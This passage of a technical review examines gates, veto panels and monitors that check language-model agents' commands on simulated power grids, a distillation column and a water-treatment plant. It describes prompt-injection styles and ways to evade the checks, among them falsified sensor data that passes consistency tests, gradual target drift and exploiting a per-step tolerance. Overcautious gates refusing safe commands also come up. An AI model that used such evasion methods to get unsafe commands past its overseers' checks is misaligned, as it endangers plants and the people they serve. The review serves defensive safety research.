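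### Whether four models fail on different attacks

Of the 149 replayed sessions, 50 defeated at least one model and none defeated all four. The developers conclude that the models' weaknesses hardly overlap. They propose a panel of four models that allows an action only when every member agrees, and calculate that it would have blocked all 50 successful sessions. They describe this result as an upper bound on what a panel could achieve.

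Low overlap is normal when each model fails rarely. If the four models failed independently at the rates in the replay, all four would fail together about once in 7,000 sessions, and at least two would fail together in about nine of the 149 sessions. At least two actually failed together in 13 sessions, which is slightly more than expected, although chance could explain the difference.

Random variation can also make two identical systems appear to have different weaknesses. When Bayoumi and colleagues repeated an attack on the same model with a new random seed, the total number of successes did not change, but about a quarter of the individual outcomes did. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) therefore compares the overlap between defences with the overlap between two runs against the same undefended model. Those two runs had a correlation of 0.62, where 1 means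 perfect agreement, and none of the 21 pairs of safeguards tested had a correlation clearly different from that. NRT-Bench replayed the attacks only once against each model, so it has no such baseline.

Attackers can also choose texts that carry over between models. Texts developed against one model often fail against others. Jain and colleagues measured a 12% transfer rate, and Bayoumi and colleagues found that only 7% of the attacks that beat a defended Qwen model also worked when replayed once against Llama with the same defence. But attacks that succeed against a robust model can transfer much better. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), injections that succeeded against GPT-5 also succeeded against other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for injections that succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model.

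*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found a group of 63 nearly identical attacks in a public competition. Together they worked across nine models and on 21 of the 41 harmful behaviours tested. So even if few randomly chosen attacks defeated more than one target, that would give little protection against someone who looked for texts of this kind.

Models' ordinary mistakes also overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026) combined several versions of a program by majority vote. Groups of three and five versions achieved only 43% and 44% of the reliability improvement expected from independent failures. When all versions came from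 one model, the figure fell below 30%.

Choosing models from different companies may help, but does not guarantee that they will fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that companies train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on the same base models. It recommends measuring how often models fail together and repeating the measurement after each update.

### What a veto panel would have to do

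The developers calculated the panel's result from four separate runs, in which each model operated its own copy of the plant. They never tested a working panel. A team that kept its plant safe may have refused the harmful action, or it may have taken a different course and never considered that action. Its success does not show that it would have vetoed the action if another model had proposed it.

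A unanimous panel would also refuse more legitimate actions, as stacked filters do. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured this effect with seven safeguards protecting a chat model. Tests of each safeguard alone suggested that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%. NRT-Bench reports no false-block rate, so it is unclear from its results whether operators could still run the plant with its panel in place.

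In the leak scenario, the team needs to start safety injection, so false blocks could cause the loss of a safety function. If the panel must be unanimous, an attacker could prevent the injection by misleading just one member. A plant could require unanimity before anyone disables protective equipment but let a single member start an emergency safety function. The second rule would make it harder for an attacker to delay a safety function, but easier to trigger safety equipment without need.

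## A text filter and a physics check compared on a power grid model

NRT-Bench had no consequence gate. In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) built one for a power grid and compared it with a text filter. The grid was small and Rafy simulated the attacks, but both defences handled the same proposed commands, so the study shows clearly how they differ.

### Well-formed commands and safe commands

A power grid consists of buses joined by branches. A bus is a connection point where generators feed power in or customers draw it out, and a branch is a line or transformer. Each branch has a rating, the most power it may carry. TwinGridShield lets a language-model agent propose only four kinds of command.

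| Command | What the agent specifies | What the gate checks |
|---|---|---|
| Redispatch (change a generator's output) | Generator and output in megawatts (MW) | Generator and branch limits |
| Open a branch (disconnect it) | Branch | Whether the grid stays connected; branch limits |
| Shed load (cut off some demand) | Bus and fraction of its load | Limits on total and critical load shed |
| No operation | Nothing | Whether the current state is within limits |

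The software first checks that a command names real equipment, fills in every required field and keeps each number within its permitted range. A command that passes can still be dangerous. In Rafy's example, a tampered work order instructs the agent to open a heavily loaded branch to clear a diagnostic code. The branch exists and the command is complete, so it passes this check. But opening the branch forces its power onto other routes, which may overload them, and it can cut part of the grid off from the rest.

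A stricter form would not solve this problem, because opening the same branch may be harmless at night, when demand is low, but cause an overload in the early evening.

### How the gate decides

Suppose two identical lines run side by side from a power station to a town and carry 50 MW each. If the agent opens one line, the other has to carry all 100 MW. The gate blocks the command if the remaining line is rated for 80 MW, because the line would overload, but releases it if the line is rated for 110 MW.

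In a larger grid, the power spreads over many routes and the gate has to calculate how much takes each one. TwinGridShield uses a DC power flow, a common simplification of the equations for an alternating-current (AC) grid. The voltage at each bus rises and falls in a wave, and the waves at different buses are slightly out of step. A bus's angle measures how far its wave is ahead or behind. In the simplified equations, the flow on a branch is proportional to the difference between the angles at its two ends:

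flow = susceptance × (angle at one end − angle at the other)

A branch's susceptance is a fixed measure of how readily it carries power. At every bus, the power generated minus the power consumed must also equal the power that leaves through the branches. A computer solves the resulting linear equations for all the angles and then all the flows. One generator, the slack generator, makes up any difference between total supply and demand.

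The gate applies the proposed command to a copy of the grid's current state, solves the equations and checks whether the predicted state belongs to a safe set. A state is in the safe set if it meets four conditions:

- The grid is in one piece and the equations have a solution.
- The flow on every branch is within its rating.
- Every generator, including the slack generator, is within its limits.
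- The load shed, both in total and from critical customers, is within its limits.

The gate releases a command only if the command is well-formed and the predicted state is inside the safe set. Otherwise, it sends nothing to the equipment, lists the limits the command would break, and refers the decision to a human operator or a separately certified controller.

This rule can block a command that would help. Suppose a line rated at 100 MW already carries 120 MW, and the agent proposes shedding enough load to bring it down to 105 MW. The gate blocks the command because 105 MW is still above the rating. The operator can order the change after the referral, but the line stays at 120 MW until then. An emergency rule could also allow commands that reduce an existing overload without creating another.

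TwinGridShield records every decision in a chained log. For each record, it calculates a digest, a short code that depends on the record and the previous digest. If someone changes a refusal to a release, the digests from that point on no longer match. Rafy altered a record in a test, and the check detected the change. Someone able to rewrite the entire log could recalculate every digest, so the operator needs to keep a trusted copy of a recent digest elsewhere.

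### The guarantee and its proof

Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid outside the safe set, provided that three assumptions hold:

1. Every command to the equipment passes through the gate.
2. The equipment carries out only the commands that the gate releases.
3. The model exactly predicts every quantity that the safe set limits.

The proof starts from the release rule, which lets the gate release a command only if the predicted state is in the safe set. Because the prediction is exact, the actual state is also in the safe set. No other command can interfere, because the equipment accepts commands only from the gate.

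The assumptions about routing are the familiar requirement that a reference monitor check every action. Engineers can largely meet them by giving the agent no credentials for the equipment, as TwinGridShield does. Exact prediction is much harder, because measurements contain errors and records go out of date.

The guarantee holds regardless of how the agent works or what an attacker wrote, but it covers only the limits in the safe set.

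### Four policies on the same proposals

The main experiment used the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test grid with five generators and 20 branches. The test case has no suitable branch ratings, so Rafy set each one at 1.35 times the branch's normal flow or 25 MW, whichever was higher. In each of 1,000 trials, the demand was varied and then one command was proposed.

A random source chose the commands. In each of 500 attacked trials, it had an 84% chance of picking an unsafe command from the eight most severe options. In each of 500 benign trials, the chance of an unsafe command was 6%, to represent an agent's ordinary mistakes. The attacks used four styles: an open order to override instructions, a disguised order, a false procedure in a retrieved document, and a claim of authority or a special role.

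Four policies then handled the same 1,000 proposals. The text filter blocked proposals that came with any of four visible markers of prompt injection.

| Policy | Unsafe releases in 500 attacked trials | Unsafe releases in 500 benign trials | Safe benign commands refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 421 | 40 | 0% |
| Form check only | 421 | 40 | 0% |
| Text filter | 210 | 40 | 0% |
| TwinGridShield | 0 | 0 | 0% |

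The form check stopped nothing because every attack command was well formed. The filter caught the open orders and the claims of authority, which contained the markers it searches for, but missed the disguised orders and the false procedures.

The text filter also missed all 40 unsafe commands in the benign trials, because they were the agent's own mistakes and there was no hostile text to find. The consequence gate blocked those commands too. Plant operators might therefore want a consequence gate even if they expect no attacks.

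The gate was about as fast as the filter, completing half of its checks within 0.18 milliseconds and 95% within 0.44. Checks on a real grid would take longer, but language-model agents often need seconds to choose an action, so there is ample time for a larger calculation.

### What the scores can and cannot support

The difference between 210 and 0 is a poor measure of how much stronger a gate is than a good filter, because Rafy chose the mix of attacks, and the mix determined the filter's score. The filter would have released all 421 unsafe commands if every attack had used a false procedure, and none if every attack had been an open order. A trained classifier would probably recognise some of the disguised orders, although adaptive attacks defeated most of the classifiers tested on general-purpose agents.

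The filter's record of no false blocks is also artificial, because none of the safe benign commands came with a marker. In a real control room, a legitimate notice about overriding an alarm might well contain one.

The gate's perfect score was close to inevitable. Rafy used the same DC model, grid state and ratings to label each command as safe or unsafe and to run the gate, so the two had to agree unless the code had a bug. Rafy accordingly presents the zero as evidence that the software follows its own rule, not that a real grid would be safe. The 84% reflects a setting of the random source, so it does not show how often an attacker could mislead a real model.

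Regardless of these choices, rewording the text can change whether the filter blocks a command, but not whether the gate does. An attacker can get an unsafe command past the gate only if the gate's model of the grid is wrong.

### When the model is wrong

In the two-line example, suppose the gate's records list the remaining line's rating as 110 MW, but the true rating is 20% lower, at 88 MW. The gate correctly predicts a flow of 100 MW, finds that this is below 110 MW, and releases the command. The line then carries 12 MW more than its true rating.

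Rafy tested this kind of error in a second experiment with 1,000 new proposals. The gate kept its original model, while the labels came from a grid whose loads or ratings differed from the model's. In the load test, the demand at each bus was randomly higher or lower than the gate's figure, by up to the stated percentage. In the rating test, every true rating was lower than the gate's figure by exactly the stated percentage. The table gives the share of truly unsafe commands that the gate released.

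| Size of error | Load measurements wrong | True ratings lower than modelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Errors in the ratings did more damage than errors in the loads because the rating errors all went in the same direction, while the random load errors partly cancelled out. Inflated ratings also hide overloads, which were the most common reason for refusal in the first experiment (330 of the gate's 461 refusals).

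A real grid is unlikely to have every rating wrong by the same amount, so 30% is better read as a stress-test result than a forecast. But Rafy also excluded trials in which the grid was already outside its true limits before the command, cases a grid operator would still have to deal with. At 20%, this removed 46 trials with load errors and 159 with rating errors.

The gate produced no false blocks in either test. With inflated ratings, it could not falsely block a command for an overload, because any flow above the recorded rating is also above the lower true rating. Rafy did not test recorded ratings that were too low, which would lead the gate to refuse safe commands.

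This experiment also gives a reason to keep a text filter in front of the gate. The filter in the first experiment stopped half the unsafe attack commands. If it did so regardless of their physical effect, it would cut the gate's 30% to about 15%. That benefit would last only until an attacker learned which words to avoid.

### How accurate grid models are

Wrong ratings are a known problem in the power industry. In North America, NERC's *Consideration of Actual Field Conditions in Determination of Facility Ratings* (2010) warned that differences between the design of transmission equipment and its condition in the field might be "both significant and widespread". NERC's *ERO Enterprise Themes and Best Practices for Sustaining Accurate Facility Ratings* (2022) described inaccurate ratings that had gone undetected for long periods. Common causes included failing to check what crews had installed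 and failing to account for equipment replaced after a storm.

Small clerical errors can produce larger gaps than those in Rafy's test. *Facility Ratings Internal Controls* (Braun and Huey, 2026), a training presentation from the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, describes three switches, two rated at 1,200 amperes and one at 2,000. If a database combines them into a single entry of 2,000, the weaker switches' true rating is 40% below the recorded one.

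The DC approximation also introduces errors. It ignores voltage changes, line resistance, and reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid and strongly affects voltage. According to *Differentiable Power-Flow Optimization* (2026), its flow estimates typically differ from those of a full AC calculation by around 20%. *Voltage-sensitive distribution factors for contingency analysis and topology optimization* (2025) simulated the loss of single branches in three test grids and found that the standard approximation made large errors in the largest grid. Rafy's experiments could not reveal such errors because their labels also came from a DC model.

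A DC gate also has no voltage limits to enforce, so a command that contributed to a rapid voltage rise could pass every check in TwinGridShield. In the blackout that hit mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, voltage rose quickly and generators disconnected in a cascade. The expert panel's final report, published by the European association of grid operators, ENTSO-E (2026), traced the blackout to many interacting factors, including gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power.

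Planners face a similar problem when they decide where a grid can supply a new data centre. *AC Assessment of DC Power Flow Screening for Data Center Hosting Capacity* (2026) counts a project as a screening error if it passes the DC check but needs more power than an AC calculation allows at that site. Engineers could test a gate the same way, by running its past decisions through an AC model and counting the released commands that break a limit.

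### The price of a safety margin

A margin compensates for an inaccurate model by making the gate stricter. With a 20% margin, the gate would limit the 110 MW line to 88 MW and block a command that would put 100 MW on it. This prevents an overload if the line's true rating is 88 MW, but it is a false block if the true rating is 110 MW. The gate would release the command only if the recorded rating were at least 125 MW.

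A 20% margin would have been restrictive in Rafy's grid. Branches with a normal flow above about 18.5 MW had ratings of 1.35 times that flow. The margin would have reduced this to 1.08 times, and demand alone could rise by 8% or more. In the 159 excluded trials, the grid was outside its limits as soon as the ratings fell by 20%, so a gate with a 20% margin would classify those states as unsafe before anyone proposed a command. In these trials, nearly one in six, it would refuse every command that did not bring the whole grid back within the reduced limits.

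Some ratings already include a margin. Staff of the US energy regulator FERC noted that many line ratings assume the worst weather, such as a hot summer day. On a cold day, the line can safely carry more, so an extra margin in the gate raises the false-block rate. Grid companies are moving to ratings that follow the air temperature, which leaves less capacity unused. But Braun and Huey point out that operating limits will then change more often, so a gate would need up-to-date limits at all times.

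*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Qianxue Xia, 2026) tested gates with a full AC model on a simulated local grid with 26 solar power systems. An agent asked for permission to let some of these systems export more power, which raises the voltage, and the gate had to keep every voltage within 5% of its normal value. With accurate data, the basic gate approved 3% of unsafe requests and refused 3% of safe ones. Adding a margin of 0.5% raised refusals of safe requests to 51%, and a margin of 1% raised them to 100%.

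Those figures are high because Xia deliberately chose difficult cases. Every safe request would have brought the voltage to within 1% of the limit, so a 1% margin had to refuse them all. On a grid that usually runs far from its limits, the same margin would refuse far fewer safe requests.

### False data that the agent and the gate share

Margins also gave limited protection against an attacker who could falsify measurements. In Xia's main attack, the attacker controlled the readings that the solar systems sent through an internet service. Software combined these readings with other measurements to estimate the state of the grid, then ran statistical tests to find inconsistent data. The attacker adjusted the false readings so that the estimated voltage fell while the tests detected almost nothing. This was possible because there were few other measurements nearby to check the false readings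 against.

The gate approved 95% of unsafe requests under this attack. A 0.5% margin reduced that to 71%, and a 1% margin reduced it to 22%, but the gate then refused every safe request. The agent and the gate both classified the commands as safe, but they relied on the same false information about the grid.

Xia then gave the gate a source of evidence outside the attacker's control. Before approving a request, the gate read up to four voltages from customers' smart meters, chosen where it expected the largest rise, and applied a simple test:

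measured voltage + predicted rise ≤ voltage limit

If the readings passed, the gate released part of the requested increase and compared the result with its prediction. Together these checks cut unsafe approvals to 3.1% and refused 22% of safe requests, a much better trade-off than either margin achieved. Giving the same meter readings to the software that estimates the grid's state worked less well, because the false data still lowered the estimate.

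The improved gate was still vulnerable because it calculated the predicted rise from the solar systems' reported output. If an attacker reported that the systems were already close to full power, the gate predicted little further rise. These attacks got 87% of unsafe requests through. Xia closed that route by calculating the rise from the operator's commanded settings instead, after which the best remaining tailored attacks succeeded 20% of the time. Independent evidence therefore has to support every number in the check, including the inputs to the model's prediction.

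Faulty records were also harder to deal with than false readings. When the records listed a solar system on the wrong phase of the three-phase grid, the basic gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the improved gate 12%. Smart meter data could not fully correct the mistake, because the same records listed which meter was on which phase.

Xia also tested how real models behave in this role, a question Rafy's random source had left open. Three Claude models received tools for reading the smart meters, and at first no gate checked their decisions. They usually compared the readings on their own initiative, and none of the 174 unsafe requests with falsified data led to a voltage violation. With an injected note that no verification was needed, two of 29 unsafe requests led to violations for Haiku 5.5, one of 29 for Sonnet 5.5 and none for Opus 5.5. A gate outside the models would have blocked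 all three violations.

These rates are far below Rafy's 84%, but the attackers did not adapt to the agents, and the agents had a trustworthy source to consult. The agents were also cautious, allowing 68% to 76% of the requested increase in safe cases with accurate data, compared with 96% for a simple script behind the improved gate.

### Several commands in a row

TwinGridShield checks one command at a time against a snapshot of the grid. If it takes a new, accurate snapshot for each command, it will reject any step that would push a branch over its limit. An attacker therefore cannot overload a branch by splitting a large change into small steps, but other sequences of commands can still cause trouble.

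Two commands may each be safe alone but not together. Suppose three identical lines carry 40 MW each and are rated for 70 MW. Opening one puts 60 MW on each of the other two, which is within their ratings. If the agent sends commands to open two of the lines and the gate checks both against the same snapshot, it releases both, and the last line carries 120 MW. The gate can avoid this by updating its copy of the grid after each release, before it checks the next command.

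A limit on total load shed, like the hourly limit on a pump's setpoint described earlier, needs a record of earlier commands. If the gate checks only that each command sheds at most 20% of a bus's current load, three commands in a row can cut the load to 51% of its original level (0.8³). *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a general specification for controlling agents, lists such combinations of individually allowed actions among the gaps in existing security. *AIRGuard* (2026) addresses this gap with a running ledger of an agent's actions and their effects. For a grid, the ledger would have to record the load before the first cut.

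A command can also keep the grid within every limit but leave it with no spare capacity. Operators therefore apply the N-1 criterion, under which the failure of any single line, generator or other element must not set off a cascade. TwinGridShield's safe set does not include this criterion, so in the two-line example it would allow the agent to open one of the 110 MW lines even though a fault on the other would then black out the town.

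These weaknesses can combine without any attacker, as they did in the European blackout of 4 November 2006. According to the *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, then the association of grid operators, a German operator switched off a double high-voltage line so that a cruise ship could pass along the river Ems. The operator's staff assumed, without a calculation, that the grid would still meet the N-1 criterion. The grid failed to meet it, and power shifted onto a line shared with a neighbouring company.

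Protective equipment at one end of that line would disconnect it at 3,000 amperes, and equipment at the other end would do so at 2,100. The dispatchers did not take the lower setting into account. About half an hour later, with the current close to that setting, they changed the connections in a substation, again without calculating the effect. They expected the current to fall by 80 amperes, but it rose by 67 and the line disconnected. Other lines then disconnected, the grid split into three parts, and more than 15 million households lost power.

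A gate with an accurate model could have predicted the rise, but it would still have released the command if its records contained only the 3,000-ampere setting. Only an N-1 check could have identified the danger in the first switching operation, while every line was still within its limits. For Rafy's 14-bus grid, that check would repeat the calculation about 25 times, once for the loss of each branch and generator. At 0.18 milliseconds per calculation, it would take less than 5 milliseconds per command.

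## Command checks tested on other simulated processes

TwinGridShield, the power grid gate, can block a command that reduces an overload without ending it. If three lines are already overloaded and no single command can relieve all three, it blocks every command, including those that would relieve them one at a time. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a gate for this situation in *SiLR*. Other researchers have tested gates on a distillation column, a control-room assistant and a water-treatment plant.

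### Recovering one step at a time

SiLR runs each proposed command on a copy of the simulated grid and compares the overloaded branches before and after. It releases the command if no further branch becomes overloaded and no existing overload grows by more than about 5%, so the grid may still be outside its limits afterwards. If SiLR refuses a command, the model can propose another, up to three per step.

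Zhou and colleagues tested four release rules on 24 starting states that each took several commands to correct. Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, controlled the grid five times from each state.

| The gate releases a command if | Full recoveries in 120 runs |
|---|---|
| Every limit holds afterwards | 0 |
| The total overload rises by no more than 5% | 96 |
| No further branch becomes overloaded | 113 |
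| No further branch becomes overloaded and no overload grows by more than about 5% (SiLR) | 120 |

TwinGridShield uses the rule in the top row. The rule based on the total failed because it accepted early commands that reduced the total but left the grid in a state from which the model could not recover it, although a conventional optimiser recovered the grid completely from one such state.

### Why a single score falls short

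A gate that checks only the total overload can release a command that makes one line's overload much worse. If two lines are each overloaded by 10 units and a command would change the overloads to 19 and 0.1, the gate releases it because the total would fall from 20 to 19.1. Checking only the largest overload can let a command push another line over its limit. For example, if one line is overloaded by 2 units and a command would leave that line and a second one overloaded by 0.9 each, the command passes because the largest overload would fall from 2 to 0.9.

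Zhou and colleagues proved that every single-number score has this weakness. If two states of the grid are each worse than the other in one respect, any such score must still rank one at least as good as the other. The gate will then accept a move from the other state to that one, even though the move makes something worse.

To see how often this matters, they listed every unsafe single command in three sets of simulated states, including one from a simulator of buildings with batteries, and applied every rule to each command. The table shows how many each rule released.

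| Rule based on | Grid with overloads (558 unsafe commands) | Buildings with batteries (11,311) | Grid with overloads and voltage violations (42,410) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total size of violations | 108 | 7,204 | 17,200 |
| Largest violation | 46 | 6,761 | 17,663 |
| Number of violations, then total size | 88 | 7,650 | 22,729 |
| No new violation | 258 | 432 | 26,817 |
| SiLR | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These lists contain only unsafe commands, so the counts do not predict how often an attack would succeed. SiLR's zeros were also almost inevitable, because its rule refuses commands that cause or worsen violations, and those are the commands the lists class as unsafe. The simpler rules' results are more informative. Checking only for new violations was the best of these rules for the buildings and the worst for both grids, so a rule that does well on one process may do badly on another.

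### False text and false measurements

In the attack tests on SiLR, the attacker could rewrite the model's standing instructions and add text to everything it read, for the whole run. One attack imitated an operator's order to use an extreme setpoint. Another inserted a false report that all readings were normal. The others told the model to do almost nothing, either directly or through a retrieved document. None of the 60 runs counted as a success for the attacker, which gives a 95% interval of 0% to 6% for the attack success rate.

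That interval treats the runs as independent, but they were five repeats of each of 12 combinations of attack and starting state, with the model set to give its most likely answer every time. If the five repeats of a combination provided no more information than a single run, the interval would extend to about 24%.

The false report could mislead the model but not the gate, because the gate does not use the text shown to the model. It recomputes the violations from the simulator before each decision and accepts that the grid has recovered only when it finds none. A gate on a real grid has no simulator that always holds the true state, so it has to rely on measurements, which Xia showed an attacker can falsify. The attackers in SiLR could not tamper with the simulator, so the result covers false text but not false sensor data.

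An attack counted as successful if the grid ended up worse than it would have with no intervention, or if the system reported a recovery that had not happened. This definition excludes attacks that persuade the model to do nothing while lines stay overloaded, although protective equipment on a real grid may then disconnect those lines. SiLR cannot prevent this inaction, because it can refuse harmful commands but cannot make the model propose useful ones.

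A separate set of 120 attacks was designed to concentrate the overload on one line without changing which lines were overloaded or raising the total much. The gate based on the total released 43, the gate that checks only for new violations released 11, and SiLR released none. An attack tailored to SiLR would more likely exploit its tolerance by making one overload almost 5% worse at every step. Over eight steps, the overload could grow by up to 48% (1.05⁸ ≈ 1.48).

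### A distillation column simulated half an hour ahead

A distillation column separates a liquid mixture by boiling it, so that the lighter component leaves at the top and the heavier one at the bottom. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash set the target composition at each end of a simulated column every five minutes. Conventional controllers then adjusted the flows to reach those targets.

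Before a new target takes effect, the gate copies the current state of the column and simulates the next 30 minutes under the proposal. It checks the predicted path against nine constraints. These limit the purity of both products and the amount of liquid held at the top and bottom, require compositions and flows to be physically possible, and keep the equipment within its range. If the path breaks a constraint or the simulation fails, the gate keeps the last target it accepted.

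This gate uses a single predicted path, whereas the shields described earlier account for the worst response the plant might give. The gate also assumes that the feed entering the column will not change during the half hour.

Rosenthal compared the language model, without the gate, with model predictive control, a standard industrial method that plans control actions using a simplified model of the process. The score is the total deviation from the target over time, so lower is better. When the column started away from its target under unusual feed conditions, 95% of the language model's runs scored below 58.6, compared with 162.1 for model predictive control. When the column started on target and the feed then changed, the corresponding scores were 3.90 and 0.38, making the language model's about ten times worse.

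NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super also did worse than conventional control after a change in the feed, though only by a factor of about two. It completed 33 of 800 runs that started away from the target, so the evidence that a language model does better in those runs comes only from DeepSeek. A plant could reasonably keep its conventional controller for steady operation and use a language model only when the column has to move to a new operating point.

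### Slow drift past the gate

The model's worst failure followed a 20% rise in feed flow. In six of ten runs without the gate, it wrongly treated the column's drifting composition as the intended one and kept moving the target to match as the column drifted further. The gate cut the worst score from 11.46 to 0.77 and the median from 6.40 to 0.49.

The gate limited the damage but did not undo it. It accepted the first target changes because it predicted no violation from each within the next 30 minutes. By the time it did predict a violation, the last accepted target had already drifted, so falling back on that target kept the column away from its specification. None of the runs that Rosenthal checked for recovery returned to the specification within the hour.

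In an early set of tests, the gate also blocked seven of the model's attempts to return to the right target, because the predicted path back broke a constraint. This did not happen in a later set. Adding one clarifying instruction to the model's prompt removed the drift from all ten runs, so it is a better remedy for this mistake than the gate.

### What triggered the 590 blocks

In the main test, which covered 200 runs, the gate checked 1,839 proposals and blocked 590 (32%). In 534 of these blocks, the predicted purity at the top of the column exceeded its upper limit of 99%, which was also the normal operating target. After several kinds of feed change, the conventional controllers settled above this target by at most 0.063 percentage points, so the gate recorded a violation no matter how sensible the proposal was.

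Rosenthal also sorted the same 590 blocks by their effect. In 318 cases, the gate replaced a harmful proposal with the correct target. In 221, it replaced the correct target with an identical one, which changed nothing. The other 51 blocks ended the run because the gate had not yet accepted any target to fall back on.

The purity limit triggered 534 blocks, and other triggers accounted for only 56. One of those 56 ended a run, so at most 55 of the 318 corrections can have come from other triggers. At least 263 corrections therefore arose because the target sat on the purity limit.

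This makes the 318 cases weaker evidence that the gate can recognise a harmful proposal. In most of them, the gate would probably have blocked the correct target too. The correction helped because the last accepted target happened to be the right one.

The same limit made one operating point unusable. With a low feed flow, all 50 runs ended at the first proposal, even though it was the correct target. The simulation predicted that purity would exceed the limit by about 0.05 percentage points, and there was no earlier target to keep. Rosenthal suggests setting the target slightly inside the limit, but has not tested this.

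### What a study of errors can show about attacks

The distillation column study involved no attacks, but it is still relevant to security because the gate treats a proposal the same way whether a mistake or an attacker produced it. The gate would also block the targets it blocked in these tests if they came from a tampered document.

The frequencies do not carry over to attacks, since an attacker would look for proposals that pass. An attacker who could influence the model might reproduce the drift by moving the target a little in each cycle, and the gate would not react until the column was within half an hour of a limit. A cap on the target's total distance from its original value, like the hourly cap on a pump's setpoint described earlier, would stop this sooner and needs no simulation.

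The rule that ends a run creates another vulnerability. In one run with no disturbance, a poor first proposal was enough to end the run. An attacker able to influence that proposal could shut down the model's control without getting any harmful target past the gate.

The gate's simulation was also an exact copy of the simulated column and always started from the column's true state, two advantages that a real gate would lack.

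### How often a gate blocks needlessly

In *FLARE*, Subrahmanyam and Choudhary (2026) measured needless refusals directly. Five open models had to reconnect customers after a fault on a simulated local grid, using reports that were sometimes sparse, noisy or out of date. Before the software closed a switch to reconnect an area, a gate tested the effect on a copy of the simulated network's true state, without using the reports.

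The gate refused 15,706 actions. When Subrahmanyam and Choudhary replayed them on a copy of the simulated process, 15,142 (96.4%) caused a physical violation. The other 564 refusals (3.6%) were needless by this test. That percentage is a share of refusals, not a false-block rate.

A gate can also have a high share of correct refusals when its limit is badly chosen. The distillation gate would score 100% on the same kind of test, because it blocked commands only after predicting a violation, yet it made an operating point unusable. Plant engineers therefore need to count both how often a gate stops normal operation and how often its predictions are right.

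Monitors with no physical model may hinder legitimate work much more. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay of recorded office-agent runs in which general monitoring rules flagged about 70% of attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. At that rate, 500 legitimate tasks a day would set off about 147 false alarms.

### An assistant that can only choose tools

Some gates check permission without predicting physical effects. In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) built an assistant for transmission grid operators and tested it on a model of the Greek network. The language model can only request a tool, with arguments such as a date or the name of a line, or give a final answer.

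Software outside the model checks each request. The tool must be one of nine on a fixed list, the arguments must have the right form, and the model may take no more than five steps per question. The software treats the reply as data and never runs it as code.

An operator must also approve the use of three of the nine tools, one that simulates the loss of lines and two that start forecasts. Each approval works once, only for the exact tool and arguments shown to the operator, and expires after five minutes by default. None of the nine tools switches equipment on the grid. The study therefore tests the approval mechanism only on actions that could do little harm, though a plant could use it for dangerous commands.

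The software also prevents the model from altering the figures that operators see. Suppose a tool finds a peak load of 8,000 megawatts at 19:00. The software stores the figure with its unit, time and source, and gives it a label such as F1. The model writes its answer using the label, and the software replaces the label with the stored figure. If the model writes a number itself, the software withholds the answer and shows a standard summary instead.

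Mylonas and colleagues tested 12 families of attack with 14 tasks, each run five times. The attacks included instructions hidden in descriptions of grid equipment, false claims of authority, reuse of an old approval, corrupted measurements and attempts to keep the model working indefinitely. In all 70 runs, the assistant used no forbidden tool, took no restricted action without approval and stayed within its five-step limit. The rules also held in all 1,416 runs of a wider comparison of four models, though most of those runs involved no attack.

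These results mainly confirm that the code enforces its own rules. They give little evidence of how well it would stop an attacker who looks for gaps in those rules, because the attacks were fixed and most families had only one task.

Removing the software also removed the approval step, so the assistant inevitably carried out all 45 restricted actions without approval. A more informative result was that only 107 of 273 answers (39.2%) contained no unsupported figures.

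The model can still choose the wrong data, date or other setting, as it did in 11 of 310 ordinary runs. In one case, it answered a question about forecast demand with a genuine figure for forecast generation. The software displays the source of each figure, so an attentive operator could notice the error. The model also still writes the words around the figures, so it could play down a real overload.

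The corrupted measurements in the tests were either not numbers or wildly implausible. The software would present a plausible false reading with the correct unit, time and source, which might make the reading more convincing.

Approval depends on an operator noticing mistakes. In three of 60 ordinary approval requests, the model proposed simulating the loss of one line when the user had asked for two. The tests could not show whether an operator would have spotted this, because a program gave the approvals.

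### When the check is itself a learned model

Many plants lack the process model that a consequence gate needs. *Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) used TimesFM, a general forecasting model from Google, on data recorded at a water-treatment test plant. If TimesFM predicts that a tank will rise above 1,000 millimetres, a language model proposes three ways to drain it. The software estimates the effect of each and chooses the one with the lowest predicted peak, if it improves on doing nothing.

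TimesFM predicts only how the level will change without any action, and a simple formula then accounts for the drain. If the proposal is to drain 20 millimetres per time step for five steps, the formula subtracts 20 from the forecast for the first step, 40 from the next, and so on up to 100. After that, it keeps subtracting 100. Gopali and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores effects such as changes in inflow. The learned model is also never used to evaluate the proposed action. The check rejected the language model's proposals when it sometimes suggested adding water to a tank that was about to overflow, but a rule that allows only draining would also have rejected them.

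Using TimesFM, the system prevented a predicted breach in five of 15 trials. Using two older forecasting methods, it prevented four and two. These counts depend on each method's own forecasts. TimesFM predicted a breach in eight trials, and the chosen drains prevented five of them, while the older method credited with four had predicted only those four. The trials did not involve draining a real tank, so they cannot show which method would protect one better.

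The system also rejected 16 of 24 proposals, but this is weak evidence about safety. It requested three proposals in each of eight trials and could choose only one, so it had to reject at least two each time.

The trials distorted the recorded water level with a sudden rise, a gradual drift or heavy noise. The drift and the noise were meant to represent faulty sensors, but the system responded as if the water had risen. At a real plant, an attacker who falsified the reading could make the system drain a tank that was not overfull.

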